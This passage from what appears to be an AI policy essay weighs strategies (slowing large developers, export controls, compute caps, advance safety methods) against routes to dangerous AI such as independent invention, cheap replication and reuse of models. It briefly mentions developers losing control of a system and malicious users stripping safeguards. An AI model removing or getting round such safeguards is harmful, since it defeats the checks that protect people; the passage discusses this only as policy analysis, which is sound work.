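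The inventor must also choose to use the method. Someone who fears losing control of the system has a selfish reason to use it, but only if it does not slow the work too much. A run of 6 × 10²² FLOP takes about six months on ten H100s. If the safety method multiplied the compute by ten, the run would take almost five years, and a group that expected competitors would be tempted to skip the method. A safety method for small groups therefore has to be effective without adding much compute. Even then, it would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

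This strategy also conflicts with the treaty. Understanding a brain-like algorithm well enough to make it safe could help someone build it, and brain-inspired AI is among the fields that Scher and colleagues might restrict. Their draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but officials would have to decide whether a paper on how the cortex learns was safety research or the last piece of knowledge someone needed to build the algorithm. Researchers could keep the most sensitive results private, but then fewer people could find errors in them.

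### Five strategies and three routes

| Strategy | Independent invention | Cheap replication | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only the largest developers | Weak: the search can continue on small machines, though with less capable AI assistants | Moderate: imitators have fewer new methods to copy | Moderate: fewer dangerous models exist to publish or steal, but existing ones remain in use |
| Use the lead to strengthen defences | Weak: only general defences help, because there may be no warning | Strong: a group that trains from scratch probably needs years to catch up | Moderate: defences can improve, but the lag is only months |
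| Control the release or export of models | None: the inventor doesn't need anyone else's model | Weak: there are fewer strong models to distil, but methods still spread | Strong before publication if other countries cooperate, and very weak afterwards |
| Cap compute, consolidate chips and limit research | Uncertain: the law deters many researchers, but inspectors could miss a small project | Strong at first: both chips and better methods are harder to get | Moderate: it prevents more capable models and large modifications, but not the use of published ones |
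| Develop safety methods in advance | Potentially strong: a careful inventor could use them, if researchers guessed the design correctly | Moderate: methods for large models may work on copies, if the group wants them | Weak: a malicious user can remove safeguards |
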